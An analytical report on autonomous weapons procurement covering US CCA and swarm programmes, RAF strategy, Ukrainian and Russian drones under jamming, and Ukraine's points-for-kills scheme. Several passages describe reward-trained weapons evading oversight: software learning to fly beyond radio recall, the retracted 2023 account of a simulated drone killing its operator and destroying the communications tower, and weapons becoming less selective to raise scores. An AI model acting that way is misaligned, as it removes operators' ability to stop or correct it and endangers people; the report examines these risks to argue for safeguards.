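A preference for losing the radio link affects a weapon's behavior only if its actions can change the link. A Harpy with no operator to call it back has no recall to avoid, and the AlphaDogfight programs controlled only a stick, rudder and throttle in a simulation without a radio link. The problem arises when software chooses routes, altitudes or radio settings, or when its possible targets include a relay station. Besides trying to prevent the preference, a buyer can therefore limit the software's ability to act on it, for example by putting the radio outside the software's control, ruling out attacks on friendly equipment and requiring routes that keep the link above a minimum strength. Testers can check these limits more easily than a trained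 network's preferences. The US directive's requirement that operators be able to deactivate a weapon's functions does not oblige buyers to take either precaution, and the ability to deactivate a drone is of little use if it has learned to fly where the signal doesn't reach.

### The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders to stop.

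News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, though he considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

The story follows the same logic as the recall example and shows why it is risky to add penalties for one bad action at a time. It could happen in training only if the simulator let the drone attack the operator and the tower, and stopped the refusals once either was gone. A designer would have little reason to build that except to study this problem. The story is not evidence about any existing drone. Heron's head-on attacks are better evidence for the general point because they happened, although they risked much milder harm.

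### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The U.S. Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly with its crewed fighters. Kendall said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. The aircraft do not necessarily carry ACE's dogfighting programs, and much of their work will be different, such as carrying extra missiles for a pilot who has already found the enemy.

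The Air Force buys the software in two parts. Flight software, which comes with the aircraft, keeps it stable and within its limits. Mission software, which can come from another company, determines how the aircraft carries out the tasks that people assign. The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of government-owned standards, so the Air Force can replace the mission software without replacing the aircraft or depending on its maker. For the prototypes, the Air Force paired mission software from Collins Aerospace with General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and mission software from Shield AI with Anduril's YFQ-44A.

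This arrangement allows the aircraft's goal-directedness to change without any change to its airframe. The same jet could follow a short list of preset tactics one year and plan its own attacks the next. Such a change should trigger another senior review if the aircraft has already had one, but it could arrive as a routine software delivery. Keeping flight software separate from mission software could also help with control. If the Air Force put boundaries and time limits in the flight software, mission software trained by reward could not override them to earn more reward.

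Kendall's statements about who authorizes weapons are in tension. In December 2023 he said, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose", though he allowed for human supervision. After his flight in May 2024, he told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. Oversight could mean that a person chooses each target or only watches. A CCA that selected a crewed fighter as a target on its own would normally need senior review.

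Kendall based his argument on speed, saying that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs a microsecond. Lockheed's program, one of those that beat human pilots, was slower than that, choosing an action every 20 milliseconds. It was still roughly ten times faster than a person, and that advantage could decide a gunfight. Speed matters much less when a missile is fired at an aircraft tens of miles away, because a pilot usually has time to approve the target.

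Flying with a fighter also makes it more practical for a CCA to get human approval under jamming. As with CODE's drones, a short link is harder to jam, so the CCA may still reach a nearby pilot when neither can reach headquarters. But the pilot may prefer radio silence, and a pilot controlling several aircraft during a fight may have little attention for each request.

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded Anduril and General Atomics production contracts for the first batch of aircraft, and awarded separate contracts for mission software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Reports differ on how many companies are competing to supply the software. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counted six, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* described a continuing competition with three other firms.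 By the end of July, the first aircraft Anduril built in Ohio had left the production line.

*Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that the Air Force wanted at least 500 CCAs by 2032, more than it had recently planned, and another 500 drones to succeed its MQ-9s. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on 2 December that a YFQ-42 had launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, in an Air Force test.

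The directive's exemption for early research no longer covers the aircraft now that they are in production. The Air Force could still avoid senior review by declaring that operators will select every target, which would probably be accurate for the first aircraft. That would be harder to claim if the Air Force later wanted the aircraft to keep fighting after losing contact with their pilots.

### The RAF's strategy

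Britain has similar plans at an earlier stage. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published in 2024, divides uncrewed aircraft by how much their loss would matter. Tier 1 aircraft are disposable and fly one or very few missions. Tier 2 aircraft should survive a mission, but the RAF accepts that it will lose some. Tier 3 aircraft are too valuable to lose routinely. The RAF wants Tier 2 aircraft, the tier closest to CCA, to be a critical part of its combat force by 2030.

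The strategy calls for aircraft that can carry out "assigned or commanded tasks without continuous human control", recognise targets automatically and operate while disconnected. Aircraft given only bounded tasks could meet these demands, but the strategy does not require limits on area, time or targets, or state who must approve an attack. Its foreword lists ethical and legal use among the questions still to be resolved.

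Its definition of "autonomous", taken from NATO, describes a system that acts to achieve goals "within defined parameters" by following "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". Heron's program fits that description well because it stayed within its designers' parameters, acted close to optimally for the score, and surprised the pilots who watched it. Under this definition, safety depends heavily on whether the parameters cover everything that matters.

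The RAF also wants a common software architecture but is less insistent on it than the Americans. It will accept separate systems now and integrate them later, to avoid delaying important equipment "for the want of perfect software solutions". This could put aircraft in service sooner, but each maker's aircraft might then enforce boundaries and respond to a lost link differently. For the most dangerous operations, the strategy would also let the RAF modify or skip some of the normal regulatory process for buying equipment. Testing how an aircraft stops would be easy to cut, because nobody would notice the omission until they tried to recall one.

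The tiers could, however, make it easier to have an aircraft stop when its time runs out. An air force that expects to lose the aircraft can order it to ditch in the sea at that point, rather than let it improvise its way home. The RAF would have to write that into the requirement, since accepting the loss of an aircraft could equally encourage a commander to let it keep searching for targets until its fuel is gone.

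## Drones under jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia already fight under the kind of jamming that the American and British aircraft programmes are preparing for, so their purchases are the best available evidence of what armies buy when links fail. The two countries make several million drones a year, and by November 2025 signal jammers were everywhere along the front, according to Reuters. The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies into a target while watching live video from its camera.

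### Where the link fails

An FPV drone needs two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands out and one carrying video back. Both tend to fail near the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres. A drone coming within that range may be 10 kilometres from its pilot. In open space, the signal from a jammer 300 metres away would then be about 1,100 times stronger at the drone than the signal from a controller of the same power. The commands stop getting through during the final approach, when the pilot needs to make the finest corrections.

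The dive toward the target can also cut the link. Even on flat ground, a drone 20 kilometres from a pilot with a 5-metre antenna falls below the horizon once it drops under about 7 metres. Russia also has larger jammers that cover wide areas, and Ukraine's jamming often disrupts its own drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces.

Most attacks therefore missed. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and to as little as 10 percent for new pilots, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Operators interviewed by CSIS put the rate at 10 to 15 percent for most missions with cheap drones, and at 30 to 50 percent only for highly skilled pilots. Signal delay contributed to the misses along with jamming. Signals can lag by two or three seconds, and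 in that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

### How terminal guidance works

With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target while the link still works and software flies the last stretch. CSIS describes how this goes with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code to unlock the targeting function and flies the drone toward the area by video.
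2. If jamming interrupts the flight on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through.
3. The pilot searches for a target, with the help of an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, and locks the drone onto a chosen point.
4. The software steers toward that point. The pilot can still nudge the drone while the link lasts, and if the link fails the drone finishes the attack by itself.

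The TFL-1, a rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, puts a red square around the target when the pilot flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, the module handles the final 400 to 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on before the drone enters a 300-metre jamming zone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed intercepted by Russia in which a Ukrainian drone locks on and keeps going after it loses its signal.

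The task is tightly bounded because a person has chosen one object and, at 80 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take about 22 seconds. Under the US directive's definitions, the weapon would be semi-autonomous. The risk is that a civilian walks up to the target during those 22 seconds and nobody can call off the attack because the link has gone.

The best reported results come from CSIS, which found that guidance raised the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. CSIS also found that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since a unit uses about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 percent. Success means landing within a "reasonable" radius, so a drone counted as successful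 might reach a tank without hitting a weak spot.

Other reports are more mixed. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) noted that front-line commanders disagreed about an 80 percent claim and that human pilots could still do better. In November 2025, RBC-Ukraine reported that the first ten TFL-1 launches in one set of tests all hit, while a pilot in a different unit, the Nemesis brigade, said that about half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. A sample of 20 strikes is small, and that result is compatible with a true rate of about 27 to 73 percent. The gain must also depend on the pilot, because someone who already hits half the time can't improve fourfold.

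The Fourth Law's chief executive told UNITED24 Media in September 2025 that the module made strikes two to four times as effective while adding 10 percent to the drone's cost. If that is right, each successful strike costs 45 to 73 percent less. These are the seller's figures, but if the added cost is correct, any gain in effectiveness above 10 percent would lower the cost of each successful strike.

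Russia has made the same choice with the Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that every mass-produced version comes with basic lock-on guidance, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone. The software follows a moving, high-contrast object that an operator has marked, but it doesn't recognise what the object is, so it could presumably switch to a similar vehicle that crossed in front.

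### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

Both armies also fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Video and commands travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the connection holds when the drone drops below the radio horizon. The pilot can watch the target, change targets or break off the attack until the moment of impact, and the drone needs no added autonomy.

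The cable's weight grows in proportion to its length. According to CSIS's study of Russia, long cables reduce payload and limit endurance, whereas the Molniya's lock-on guidance offers comparable resistance to jamming while preserving range, explosive load and battery life. A cable can also snag or break, and a break cuts the drone's link to its operator. Lock-on guidance adds only a small module, such as the TFL-1, which costs $50 to $100. Reliable figures for the cost of fibre-optic drones, or for their share of all attacks, are hard to find.

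An army that asks for a drone able to hit vehicles under heavy jamming can buy one controlled through a fibre-optic cable, one with lock-on guidance, or one that searches for targets on its own. If it asks for a drone that operates "without communications", it rules out, perhaps unintentionally, the fibre-optic drone, which is the only option that keeps a person in control until impact.

### V2U and the evidence for drones that choose targets

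Ukrainian military intelligence says the Russian V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. The attack version carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. It navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. Recovered wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run neural networks.

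That computer is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could also be there for terrain navigation. Calibre Defence accepted that the V2U could detect and attack Ukrainian forces if its makers had trained the software well, but thought there was "likely a lot of nuance" in the assessment. UNITED24 Media reported that operators could also take manual control of the early drones over a Ukrainian mobile network.

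The radio equipment is better evidence. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. No pilot could have chosen the later drones' targets during flight, but the drones could have been flying to coordinates that someone set before launch. The missing modem therefore has to be considered alongside the drones' software and behavior.

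In the best-known account of that behaviour, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a sign of group decision-making, but V2Us still had modems then, so an operator may have redirected them. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by wing markings, but says this is an inference.

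It is unclear how well the software can tell targets apart. According to CSIS, it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available network for detecting objects in images, and recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 normally assigns each object to a class. A drone that doesn't classify objects might not distinguish an army lorry from a bus.

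In a July 2026 paper for CSIS, Bondar and Mande judged that nobody had fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later in the paper, they wrote that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The statements are consistent if they use different standards. Bondar and Mande describe end-to-end autonomy as giving a machine a goal and letting it plan the route, find the target and choose how to strike. A drone that follows a preplanned route and then picks its own target doesn't meet that standard, but would still be an autonomous weapon under the US directive.

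### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

Stronger evidence came from a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined this drone and others like it. The drones were Molniyas, which normally attack targets an operator has marked. These had cameras and Jetson computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that flew that day emitted no radio signals. The computers' data was unencrypted, and investigators said the code showed which kinds of object the drones would attack.

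According to investigators, people sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick out a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tank. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that she considered the chips the best evidence yet that Russia was experimenting with AI.

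The evidence comes from one side of the war, and the Times reporters photographed modules from two other drones, not the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Still, the missing antennas, the radio silence and the code support the same conclusion, and together they are stronger evidence than the V2U reports of 2025.

If the account is right, the task was quite tightly limited to one petrol station, one kind of object and one warhead. These limits did not protect anyone, because the people who set them chose a civilian petrol station in a city. The drone hit a building on the way, and the software does not seem to have mistaken a person for a tank.

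Ukraine has tried similar weapons. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, summarises a New Scientist report of a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone developer, said the drones lost contact on entering a designated area, then searched for and attacked targets without further human input. People later found dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed lorry there, according to Toggweiler's *Ukraine*. Ukraine did not adopt the technology widely. Meduza reports, citing Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, that Ukrainian forces are now testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

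| | Fibre-optic cable | Lock-on guidance | Search by the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object | Pilot, until impact | Pilot, before the last stretch | Software, within a class and place people set |
| Can anyone stop it under jamming? | Yes, while the cable holds | Not once the link fails | No |
| Range | Depends on cable length | As far as the pilot can fly and see the target | 40–60 km for the battery V2U |
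| Added equipment | Cable and spool | $50–100 for a TFL-1 | A computer costing a few hundred dollars |
| Known use | Both armies, share unclear | Routine in both armies | Russian combat use, Ukrainian trials |

### Points for verified strikes

Ukraine's procurement directly rewards hits. In late 2024 its digital ministry launched the Army of Drones Bonus, also called e-points. The head of Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* describes the scheme. A unit that destroys a Russian target with a drone submits video proof, receives a set number of points for that type of target, and exchanges the points for new drones.

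In August 2025 the government connected the points to an online marketplace and to Delta, its battlefield management software. By then units had ordered 22,000 drones and other systems, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* reports more than 400 participating units and orders worth 33 billion hryvnias in under a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that 95 percent of drone units had joined the scheme, and the ministry publishes a leaderboard.

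This favours better guidance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone costs one point and an average hit earns five. At a 15 percent hit rate, each launch earns 0.75 points, which is less than a replacement costs, so the unit's stock shrinks. At a 75 percent hit rate, with a drone that costs 1.1 points, each launch earns 3.75 points, enough to buy 3.4 more drones. Units that buy better guidance can then buy more of it, and suppliers who raise the hit rate win orders without waiting for a ministry to write a specification. Manufacturers can also get up to 70 percent of the price in advance, according to Ukrinform's *DM Fedorov*.

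Officials have used the scoring to influence what units do. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, they extended it from drone strikes to reconnaissance, and in 2026 to snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation, with more points for innovative use of technology. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reports a plan to multiply points according to the distance of the strike, because the ministry wanted to cut Russian supply lines and kill drone crews. If a nearby target is worth ten points and a crew hits it 40 percent of the time, each attempt earns four points on average. A distant target with the same score that the crew hits 25 percent of the time earns an average of 2.5 points per attempt, but doubling its score raises that to five and makes it the better choice.

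How far the points changed units' choice of targets is harder to establish. As minister, Fedorov said they had "already changed the approach to warfare", and officials would be unlikely to keep adjusting the values if they thought nobody responded. But commanders' orders and new drones with longer range also affect what units hit, and nearly every drone unit is enrolled, which leaves few others for comparison. The most likely side effect is that units neglect tasks that score badly. Under the principle that destruction earns equipment, a crew that rightly breaks off a doubtful attack would earn nothing for doing so.

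The points reward soldiers and, through the soldiers' orders, suppliers. Unlike the scores used to train the AlphaDogfight programs, they are not a machine's objective. A TFL-1 tracks whatever target the pilot has marked and has no information about what that target is worth. A developer could train target-selection software to maximise the points, and the scheme's verified strike records might be useful for this, but there is no sign that anyone has done so.

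The demand for video may even slightly discourage the use of autonomous drones. A drone that attacks without a link sends back no picture of the result, so its unit must film the strike with a second drone to claim points.

### Who decides in Ukraine

So far, jamming has mostly led to lock-on guidance, because a pilot near the front usually sees the target before losing the link to the drone. The software then has to guide the drone for only a few hundred metres. Having the drone search for a target itself becomes attractive when the link fails long before the target comes into view, as it would for a small drone flying to a city tens of kilometres away, but searching is much harder. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade told RBC-Ukraine that reliable AI targeting was "extremely difficult", particularly for recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

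Long-range drones don't have to search for their targets if people plan enough in advance. An operator of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that each mission came with a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages. In early 2025 a person still flew most of the final approach. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), by June 2026 the defence ministry was describing drones whose onboard computers take over at that stage and analyse live video to identify military equipment.

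Ukrainian officials told CSIS that people decide whether to attack and can override the software. The officials want to automate everything else, from gathering intelligence to flying the drone. Human control over attacks was a practice and a shared intention rather than a legal requirement. As of March 2025, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, although it planned to align with international law. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets.

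The pilot's role in choosing targets can shrink without any change to the rule. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»* quotes praise for software that spots a target a kilometre away and marks it with a square when the person watching may not see it at all. A pilot who approves that square has formally selected the target but is relying on the software to identify it, much as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

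Suppliers are working to reduce human involvement further. The Fourth Law wants pilots only to launch a drone and mark a waypoint. The drone would then bomb its target and return in radio silence. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software could already accept missions to find and destroy targets within a specified zone without communications. The software recognises objects including infantry, tanks and civilian cars. Amy McAuliffe, in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Lock-on guidance has not done that, but the Crimean tests, if Fedorov described them correctly, already go beyond the practice officials described in 2025.

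## How the Pentagon buys drone swarms

Ukrainian units choose their own drones and exchange points for them, whereas the Pentagon is trying to acquire large numbers of drones through a few central programmes. The programmes' calls for proposals mostly describe the mission rather than the drone's design. They reward finding and hitting targets under jamming, but most give little detail on when a drone has to stop.

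### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched the Replicator initiative in August 2023. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, it aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, by August 2025. The Pentagon missed that date, as Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reported. Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), started late in 2025 with $225 million. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for DAWG for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the initial amount.

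A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small drones that destroy themselves in the attack. The Pentagon plans to spend $1.1 billion on it in four rounds, and the programme's website gives a goal of more than 200,000 drones by 2027. In the first round, the Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Seeks Solutions For $150 Million First Phase Of Drone Dominance Program*. The second round calls for 60,000 more at $3,500 or $4,500 each, plus $3,250 for each warhead. The Pentagon has also added a $32 million contest for 1,200 reusable bombers, described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New 'Gauntlet' Mission C Competition*.

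Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has reorganised the offices in charge of drones. In July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each armed service will add its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

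A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the Autonomous Warfare Command's initial operational capability. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials also plan to confer with Congress about the command's legal powers by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

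All these goals are quantities, prices and dates, but the quantities create a demand for autonomy even without jamming. CSIS reports that three to six people typically work on a single FPV strike in Ukraine, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. An army that wants to launch hundreds of drones at once can't spare that many people for each one, so it needs software that lets one person direct a group.

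### What the Drone Dominance contest rewards

The Pentagon published the second-round solicitation, *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), in April through a contracting channel called S2MARTS. Firms could compete in long-range strikes, at 5 to 20 kilometres, or in attacks within 2 kilometres, including inside buildings and tunnels. They had to qualify at a trial in Michigan and then deliver 120 drones on time. Military pilots would fly those drones in the final event, Gauntlet II, planned for August.

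The evaluation covers performance in the Gauntlet, military operators' opinions, and each firm's supply chain and production. In the Gauntlet, evaluators give heavy weight to speed of deployment, tempo, strike accuracy and the mental load on the operator, and treat performance under jamming as "paramount". The winner of each mission receives an order for 8,000 drones, and the fifth-placed firm receives an order for 4,000. For long-range drones, these orders are worth $36 million and $18 million respectively, excluding warheads.

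The solicitation also lists optional features that might distinguish a drone from its competitors, including onboard logic that lets it "continue its mission after the command link is severed". The text does not specify whether the drone would finish an attack the pilot had chosen or look for a new target. No clause requires a person to approve each target, requires a way to recall a drone, or limits the area or duration of a search. Wrong attacks may still lower scores, because the scenarios require operators to identify enemy assets correctly, but the government does not share its scoring method.

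Because the prices are fixed, a firm pays for any feature it adds that the buyer hasn't asked for. Suppose a dependable recall function costs $100 a drone. The winner of an 8,000-drone order would spend $800,000 to include it, and would gain nothing unless the evaluators tested recall or the operators noticed it.

Some limits come from the warhead requirements. The Drone Dominance Program ran a companion contest for warheads, and drone makers must use a warhead that meets its rules. These require a safe-separation timer, arming by command, and "mission termination or sterilization logic" (sterilizing a warhead makes it unable to detonate). The rules don't specify what should trigger termination. Arming by command also isn't the same as approving a target, because a pilot could arm the warhead before the link fails and before the drone has found anything.

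So far the contest has not favoured the most autonomous designs. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reported that a fibre-optic drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, led the first round with 99.3 points. For the second round, Gauntlet II, the Pentagon required every drone to have a wireless link and said it would test fibre-optic drones both with and without their cables. These rules guard against a broken cable but reduce the advantage of fibre-optic drones, which keep a pilot in control until impact. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* reported that the second round would involve continuous jamming and give more credit for target recognition and terminal guidance.

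### Two calls for drone boats

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, issued a call for interceptor boats in January 2024. The call, reproduced in sUAS News' *Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary (PRIME) Small Unmanned Surface Vehicle (sUSV)* (2024), describes boats that cross hundreds of miles of sea, wait in an assigned area, and sprint to intercept a vessel trying to get away. DIU also wanted software for "dynamic multi-agent optimization", which would let the boats divide up a pursuit much as CODE's drones divided up targets.

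The boats had to adapt if they lost one of the group or if the fleeing vessel used bystanders to block them. They also had to avoid collisions and "safely continue the mission" if communications failed. The call doesn't specify who designates the vessel to chase, when the boats should give up, whether anyone can recall them, or what they should do when they catch the vessel. It does list the ability to carry "effectors", which can include weapons, among the less important features. In a crowded shipping lane, software scored only on closing the distance would treat a fishing boat as an obstacle to steer around, and nothing in its scoring would make it abandon a chase that endangered the fishing crew.

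In the summer of 2026 the same office wrote a tighter call for armed drone boats. DIU's *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)* offers up to $100 million in prizes, with another $200 million budgeted for follow-on contracts, for boats that launch at least two aerial drones. Operators must be able to keep "positive control" of the boats and drones throughout the mission. Expendable drones should have "fail-safe mission-abort protocols", mainly to avoid leaving unexploded warheads behind. Autonomous pursuit is "desired but not required".

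DIU intends these boats to work under jamming too, and the second test includes active jamming. But positive control depends on a communications link, and the call doesn't specify what an armed drone should do if it loses that link completely. The call also makes operators' workload a scoring criterion, which presumably favours designs that need less supervision.

| | Drone Dominance, second round | Interceptor boats, 2024 | Armed drone boats, 2026 |
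|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Accuracy, tempo, range, ease of use, production; price is fixed | Production rate, range, speed, interception, teamwork | Area covered, effects per mission, reliability, cost, production |
| Jamming | "Paramount" | Must work without satellite navigation; resistance to radio jamming desired | Tested under active jamming |
| Human approval | No clause | No clause | Drones act "under operator command" |
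| Recall | No clause, apart from the warhead's termination logic | No clause | Mission abort for expendable drones |
| Lost link | Continuing the mission may earn credit | Continue the mission safely | Resilient links, but no rule for a blackout |
| Limits on area | No clause | Assigned operating area | Defined operating areas |

A finished weapon may have a safeguard that the solicitation doesn't mention. The US directive applies whether or not a solicitation repeats it, and the contract or a classified annex may be stricter. The documents for Drone Dominance's third round, listed on NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* page, include a software safety programme for armed drones that may fill some of the gaps. But bidders design for the published text first, and they may already have chosen the radio and the computer by the time a later document requires a recall function.

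### Giving a swarm its orders in plain English

In 2024, DIU began looking for software to run large swarms, under the name Autonomous Collaborative Teaming. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming* lists the features DIU wanted, including mission management, a way to merge detections from many sensors, and screens for managing hundreds of vehicles. DIU chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of vehicles and so "improve their lethality and efficiency", according to DefenseScoop.

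In January 2026 DIU, DAWG and the Navy offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for many vehicles. Firms go through increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they fail one, according to DIU (2026), which describes no other scoring. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, wanted commanders to be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A commander could use constraints and timing to limit a task tightly, but the software would presumably also accept an order without either.

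Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample order from DIU's guidance to firms. The order tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat or specify how to respond to one, so a commander could give it wanting either a report or an attack. The software could ask which the commander meant if it had a working link, but the guidance expects intermittent connections, and Breaking Defense describes the goal as software that adapts its plan without stopping to ask for new instructions.

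One useful safeguard in the guidance requires the software to show operators realistically whether they are in contact with the vehicles and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This display shows operators when they have lost control, but it does not restrict what the vehicles do next. Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why, but an operator can understand an attack without having approved it.

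The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) went further in March 2026 with its *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026). It asks for at least four drones that work together "in a non-deterministic manner" under jamming and complete missions such as "Find, Fix, Finish" (detect a target, pin down its position and attack it). Non-deterministic behaviour can vary between runs that start from the same conditions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports other desired features, including "minimal operator intervention", "adaptive and emergent behaviors" and learning in the field that can adjust "confidence thresholds" during a mission.

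Adjustable thresholds are a concern because Kish and colleagues found that a weapon scored only on its attacks on real targets can raise its score by becoming less selective late in a flight. Swarm Forge's buyers could prevent this by capping wrong attacks or letting only an operator change the threshold. The solicitation promises "meaningful human command" over the swarm, but neither its overview nor DefenseScoop's account defines the phrase.

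An early Swarm Forge experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person or the software chose a target. In Florida on 8 January 2026, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three mock tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, the swarm was semi-autonomous under the US directive, even though it planned its own attack.

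### Who gains freedom when a buyer asks for an outcome

For about two decades, the armed services sent requirements for important systems to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, for approval. In August 2025, the Pentagon began a reform that ended this process, known as JCIDS. The council now ranks the military's main operational problems, a new board directs money toward solving them, and the services approve most of their own requirements.

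DIU's call for interceptor boats came out 19 months before the reform, so the reform did not cause the loose wording in the drone solicitations. DIU's buying rules already described its calls as "a broader problem statement than a traditional government solicitation", which DIU says is meant to leave room for ideas that nobody in government had considered. The reform spreads a similar approach to the rest of the Pentagon.

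When the Pentagon asks for an outcome, it first gives the supplier freedom to choose how to achieve it. The first round of Drone Dominance judged drones largely by how well they completed missions, and a pilot controlled the top-scoring drone through a cable. This is only one result, but it shows that a broad problem statement can lead to a machine with very little freedom to act on its own.

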